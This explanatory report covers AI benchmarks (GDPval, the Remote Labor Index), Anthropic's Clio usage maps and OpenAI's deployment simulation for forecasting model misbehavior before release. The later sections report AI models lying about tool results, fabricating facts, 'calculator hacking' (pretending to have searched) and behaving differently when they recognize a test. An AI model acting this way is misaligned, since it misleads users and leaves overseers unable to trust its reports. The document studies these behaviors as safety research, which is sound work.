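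Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results, from September 2025. Graders judged 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, which saves little time once checking and rework are included. The model worked about 90 times faster than a professional, who needed 404 minutes for the average task, but checking its work took 109 minutes. If the professional then redid the 61% of tasks that GPT-5 lost, the average would be about 5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. This calculation understates the saving, because many of the losing deliverables were usable. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losses, they rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, and in 23% of cases they preferred the model's version.

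GDPval scores rose quickly. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a new record for GPT-5.5. By September, OpenAI had left GDPval out of the professional-work results in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its new model.

The scores for late-2026 models come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In late November, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on the 220 public tasks with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). These three are effectively tied, since each score has a margin of error of about 26 points. Claude Fable 5.2 was sixth with 1830. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, one of three AI models from OpenAI,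 Google and Anthropic judges each pair of deliverables, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into scores. The company sets the scale by giving a DeepSeek model 1600 points. The models are compared only with one another, so the scores don't measure how often they match a professional.

### What the tasks leave out

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval has no manual work, no communication between people, no proprietary software and little that depends on unwritten knowledge. A model gets one request and gives one answer, without asking questions or revising a draft after feedback. Professionals rated 89% of the requests well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as they would expect in practice. But that rating applies to a job somebody has already defined, and defining it is often part of the work. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client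 before deciding to write a brief.

GDPval tested the effect of missing context by shortening the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests and struggled in particular to work out the context. Its results on the full requests therefore overstate how well it would have handled vaguer ones.

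Messier work can also change which model looks better. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor on the GDPval tasks but about 90 points above it on a separate test built from multi-week projects with thousands of source files. AI models did much of the judging in both tests, and Astra took far fewer steps than its predecessor on the GDPval tasks, so the messiness of the projects may not be the only cause of the reversal.

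Formatting may have influenced the professional graders as well. When Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' written reasons, they found that graders cited broken formatting for 5.1% of GPT-5's deliverables and factual errors for 2.2%. Formatting faults are easy to see, whereas a grader with an hour or two can miss a wrong figure in a long spreadsheet. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to check its layouts and had it pick the best of four attempts. Its win rate rose by five percentage points, though the extra attempts may account for some of the gain. Clients care whether a slide is legible, so some weight on appearance is justified, but Brand and Burnham are concerned that OpenAI has not explained how it gets graders to judge as a paying customer would.

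### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, built by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses work that clients have already paid for. It has 240 projects from the freelance site Upwork. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that they represent over 6,000 hours and $140,000 of work. Freelancers supplied the client's brief, the input files and the finished work they had delivered. Human evaluators decide whether an AI agent's version is at least as good as the freelancer's, which corresponds to a win or a tie in GDPval.

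| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals write them from experience | Completed freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, animation, design, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| GPT-5.2, wins and ties | 71% | 2.5% |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports newer scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best score when the index launched was 2.5%. Some of the rise comes from better test conditions, including up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent that criticizes drafts.

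The gap between the two benchmarks probably has more to do with the kind of work than with the length of the projects. Within the Remote Labor Index, models do no worse on projects that took people longer. In one project there, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, along with photorealistic images in two colors of gold. Such projects require skilled use of graphical software, which AI agents still handle poorly, while GDPval consists mostly of research and writing.

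Using real projects makes each task in the index more realistic, but the projects are not a random sample of remote work either. Brand and Burnham note that the organizers kept only projects whose results evaluators could judge by looking or listening, which favors multimedia. The organizers also depended on freelancers willing to hand over old work for an average of $41. The two benchmarks cover such different kinds of work that a model can do well on one and badly on the other without either result being wrong.

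The index also provides a check on AI graders. The Center for AI Safety calibrated an automated judge on earlier models, then applied it to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The judge passed 17.9% and 18.8% of their projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. If AI judges behave similarly on GDPval's tasks, Artificial Analysis's leaderboard is a reasonable guide to which models are better, but an AI judge could greatly overestimate how often those models match professionals.

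## Conversation logs as a map of use and as a source of test cases

OpenAI did not know how often professionals do each kind of task in GDPval. But companies that run AI assistants keep logs of people's conversations, and they can sort these by task to make a usage map, which shows how often people use their service for each kind of task. They can also replay the conversations to see how a new model would respond.

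### How Clio sorts conversations

People tell Claude private things, and no team could read millions of conversations anyway. Anthropic therefore has Claude do the reading, in a system called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

1. Draw a random sample of conversations, for example a million from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai.
2. Have Claude summarize one feature of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, without private details.
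3. Cluster similar summaries, much as the Arena's researchers did with prompts.
4. Discard any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. Have Claude name and describe the remaining clusters, remove any whose description still contains private information, and arrange the rest from broad to narrow.

Analysts see only the descriptions and sizes of the clusters. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated check found that about 10% of the conversations and none of the final descriptions contained information that could identify a person or small group.

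To measure Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. But the researchers gave Clio the 20 topics, so the test shows how well Clio sorts conversations into good categories, not how well it finds those categories. When Clio made its own categories, it put many conversations about geopolitics in a cluster about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. Reviewers also read 100 randomly chosen real conversations and judged 93% of Clio's summaries accurate. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the requests.

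### From conversations to occupational tasks

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in 2025, uses Clio to match conversations to O\*NET tasks. The database's 19,530 task statements do not fit into one prompt, so *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) arranges them in a tree with 12 broad groups at the top and 474 narrower ones below. Claude first screens out conversations unrelated to any occupation. For each of the others, it picks the best broad group, then the best narrower group within it, then a task.

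Human reviewers checked 150 of these matches and judged 95.3% acceptable at the top level, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% for the final task. They used conversations on which users had sent feedback, because the privacy policy allowed them to read those. These conversations may not be typical.

Matching a conversation to a task does not show what the user's job is. If someone asks for help with their own diet, the conversation counts toward dietitians' tasks. Handa and colleagues also dropped every task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts, so in a sample of a million conversations, any task that makes up less than 0.0015% of them is missing from the map.

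Other companies use different methods. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Microsoft and OpenAI match conversations to O\*NET's broader work activities instead of its individual tasks, and each chooses its own model as the classifier. Differences between the companies' maps may therefore come from the methods as well as the users.

### What moves the map

Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026. This was partly because coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. Coursework also fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up.

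Only some of this reflects a change in what people want from AI. When programmers switch products, the map of Claude.ai use changes even if they keep making the same requests. The map also depends on what counts as one task. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, splits a job into many small API calls, which the index labels as separate tasks, while a long chat on Claude.ai counts once.

Each of these samples covered about a week. For a later report, Anthropic switched to sampling conversations every day and found that personal use rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. A full week includes both, but a weekday-only sample would understate personal use by about four percentage points, assuming equal traffic each day. Even a full week can be unusual. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.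 The main sample for the first Economic Index ran from December 16 to 23, 2024, just before Christmas.

### Who and what the map leaves out

Computing and mathematical work makes up about 30% of Claude's use but only 4% of US employment. A benchmark of how well Claude serves its current users should give this work a weight of about 30%, while a benchmark of work in general should give it about 4%. Anthropic describes the use as "not broadly representative of the US economy".

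The maps of Claude.ai also cover only one company's customers and exclude those on its business plans. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, they got quite different results. WildChat had many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test a model's limits, as one might expect from the Arena's self-selected visitors.

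The most basic limit of logs is that they contain only tasks people already bring to AI, and a larger sample cannot fix this. If users learn that a model is bad at something, they may stop asking for it, and the model will then do better on logged requests than on everything people would like it to do. Anthropic's data are consistent with some selection of this kind. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap shrank to about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same task, though it was about four with further controls. Skill may explain some of the remaining gap, but the data also omit people who were dissatisfied and left.

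### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

A usage map shows how common each kind of task is, but it does not supply test questions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which uses logged conversations as test cases. They draw user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and keep only the conversation through that message, called the conversation prefix. The unreleased model then writes the next reply.

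Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including hateful content and lying about the results of a tool. The researchers use the share of replies showing each kind as the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is public, they grade a sample of its real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

Of the projects described so far, this one comes closest to the random sampling that Brunswik preferred, because every eligible message has the same chance of selection. But the sampling frame includes only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out temporary chats, business customers and any conversation with an attached file.

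Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of 1.5-fold. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of this size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

### How good the forecasts were

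OpenAI already had a test set called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. It is therefore a selected sample, while the simulation uses a representative one. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for Challenging Prompts.

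This gap is less impressive in the detailed results. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where the set drew no unsafe answers from any model and so could not predict a change. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

A much cheaper forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. For GPT-5.4, the results for five of the categories were as follows, in cases per 100,000 replies:

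| Misbehavior | "No change" forecast | Simulation | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation beat the "no change" forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average, because its errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its better forecasts in categories such as lying about tools. It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. However, a "no change" forecast is bound to do badly in those categories, and nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

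The largest error was 21-fold, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the prefixes now came from the right period, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real service. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that they had generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. The sample of situations was fairly good, but the simulation did not reproduce them faithfully.

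The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before its release, and revised them in April after improving the simulation. They had not yet looked at the outcomes, so the revised forecasts are still a fair test of accuracy. But the revised forecasts came too late to affect the release, so they were not a full test of the method as a guide to release decisions.

### Tests that look like ordinary use

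Models sometimes behave differently when they recognize a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 5.1% of the replayed ones and 5.4% of real traffic as tests. For standard evaluations, the share was at least 98.9%, largely because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations therefore have an advantage over invented tests, but not necessarily over tests selected from real conversations, which OpenAI notes many of its older evaluations also use.

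Replay is harder for AI agents, because their next step depends on files, websites and other things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected by chance. When the second model lacked the extra resources, the rate was 11.6%.

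The method still tests only one reply at a time. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. People may also bring a more capable model requests that do not appear in any earlier log.

### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private logs, but they can use WildChat. To build it, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI offered free access to OpenAI's models and collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) explains that users had to consent twice to publication. The chatbots were on Hugging Face, a site for machine-learning developers, so the users were probably more technical than most. Heavy users are also especially prominent in the data.

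Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. The forecasts were off by 2.44-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold using recent private data. This is a modest loss, given that the WildChat conversations were two to three years old. WildChat was less useful for predicting which of two models would misbehave more often. Predictions based on it were correct 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be correct about 50% of the time.

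In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that predictions from public chat data had errors about 37 times larger in six categories of agent-related behavior, including lying about tools, than in the other categories. In about two-thirds of the conversations they sampled, the user wrote at most two messages, and 3% of the conversations contained only a greeting. Such conversations give a model few chances to misreport a long series of actions.

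Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios to provoke serious misbehavior. Of the 55 possible pairs among the 11 models in both rankings, 53 came out in the same order. One possible explanation is that some models behave better in both everyday and invented situations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common faults such as made-up facts may instead largely determine Petri's overall scores too, in which case the agreement would provide little evidence about rare, serious harms.

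*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) uses two newer public collections, a WildChat release that runs to July 2025 and ShareChat, which contains conversations that users of several chatbots shared publicly. People probably share conversations that they find unusually interesting or funny, so ShareChat may not represent typical use.

### Harms too rare for a uniform sample

OpenAI says its simulation cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million conversations.

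Williams and colleagues propose using stratified sampling, the oversampling and reweighting discussed in connection with Björkman, to target conversations where a failure is likely. Suppose all cases of the one-in-ten-million failure occur in a recognizable thousandth of the traffic, such as conversations about explosives. The failure rate there is one in 10,000, so 100,000 of those conversations would yield about ten failures. Dividing that rate by 1,000 gives the rate for all traffic. But this works only if the testers know which part of the traffic to sample, and it does not help with failures that arise from a new ability that no past conversation called on.

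Clio also misses rare behavior because it discards small clusters. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum sizes and lets a few authorized employees trace results back to accounts. In one case, Clio revealed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the pattern exposed a spam operation.

### Access for outside researchers

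AI companies decide what to publish about their logs, and "there is no independent source to corroborate it," Anka Reuel of Stanford told Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that recent usage reports by two companies do not mention erotic content, which may be a gap. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which combines 24,521 conversations from seven collections made with users' consent. The conversations cover 52 models but only about 5,000 users, so the Observatory can show how use varies between models better than it can estimate the overall mix of uses.

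In 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study its data with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each team wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that more than half of the conversations it studied involved consequential tasks, although earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves.

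The researchers received only aggregate results. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) says the company could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. Anthropic removed or edited clusters covering less than 5% of the conversations in each study, mainly clusters describing how users had evaded its safeguards. Privacy remains a concern, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies attacks on Clio. Anthropic had a team at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results, and the team could not.

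Because the researchers could not read the conversations, they could not check Claude's answers against them. They first tested their questions on WildChat, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic also warns that the wording of a question can produce a false finding. If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will name a fault even where there was none, unless the question allows it to answer that nothing went wrong.

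The pilot was slow and expensive, and Anthropic has not yet decided how far to expand it. It also gave outsiders only a kind of usage map. To replay recent conversations with a new model, they would need the conversations themselves or a company willing to run the test for them.
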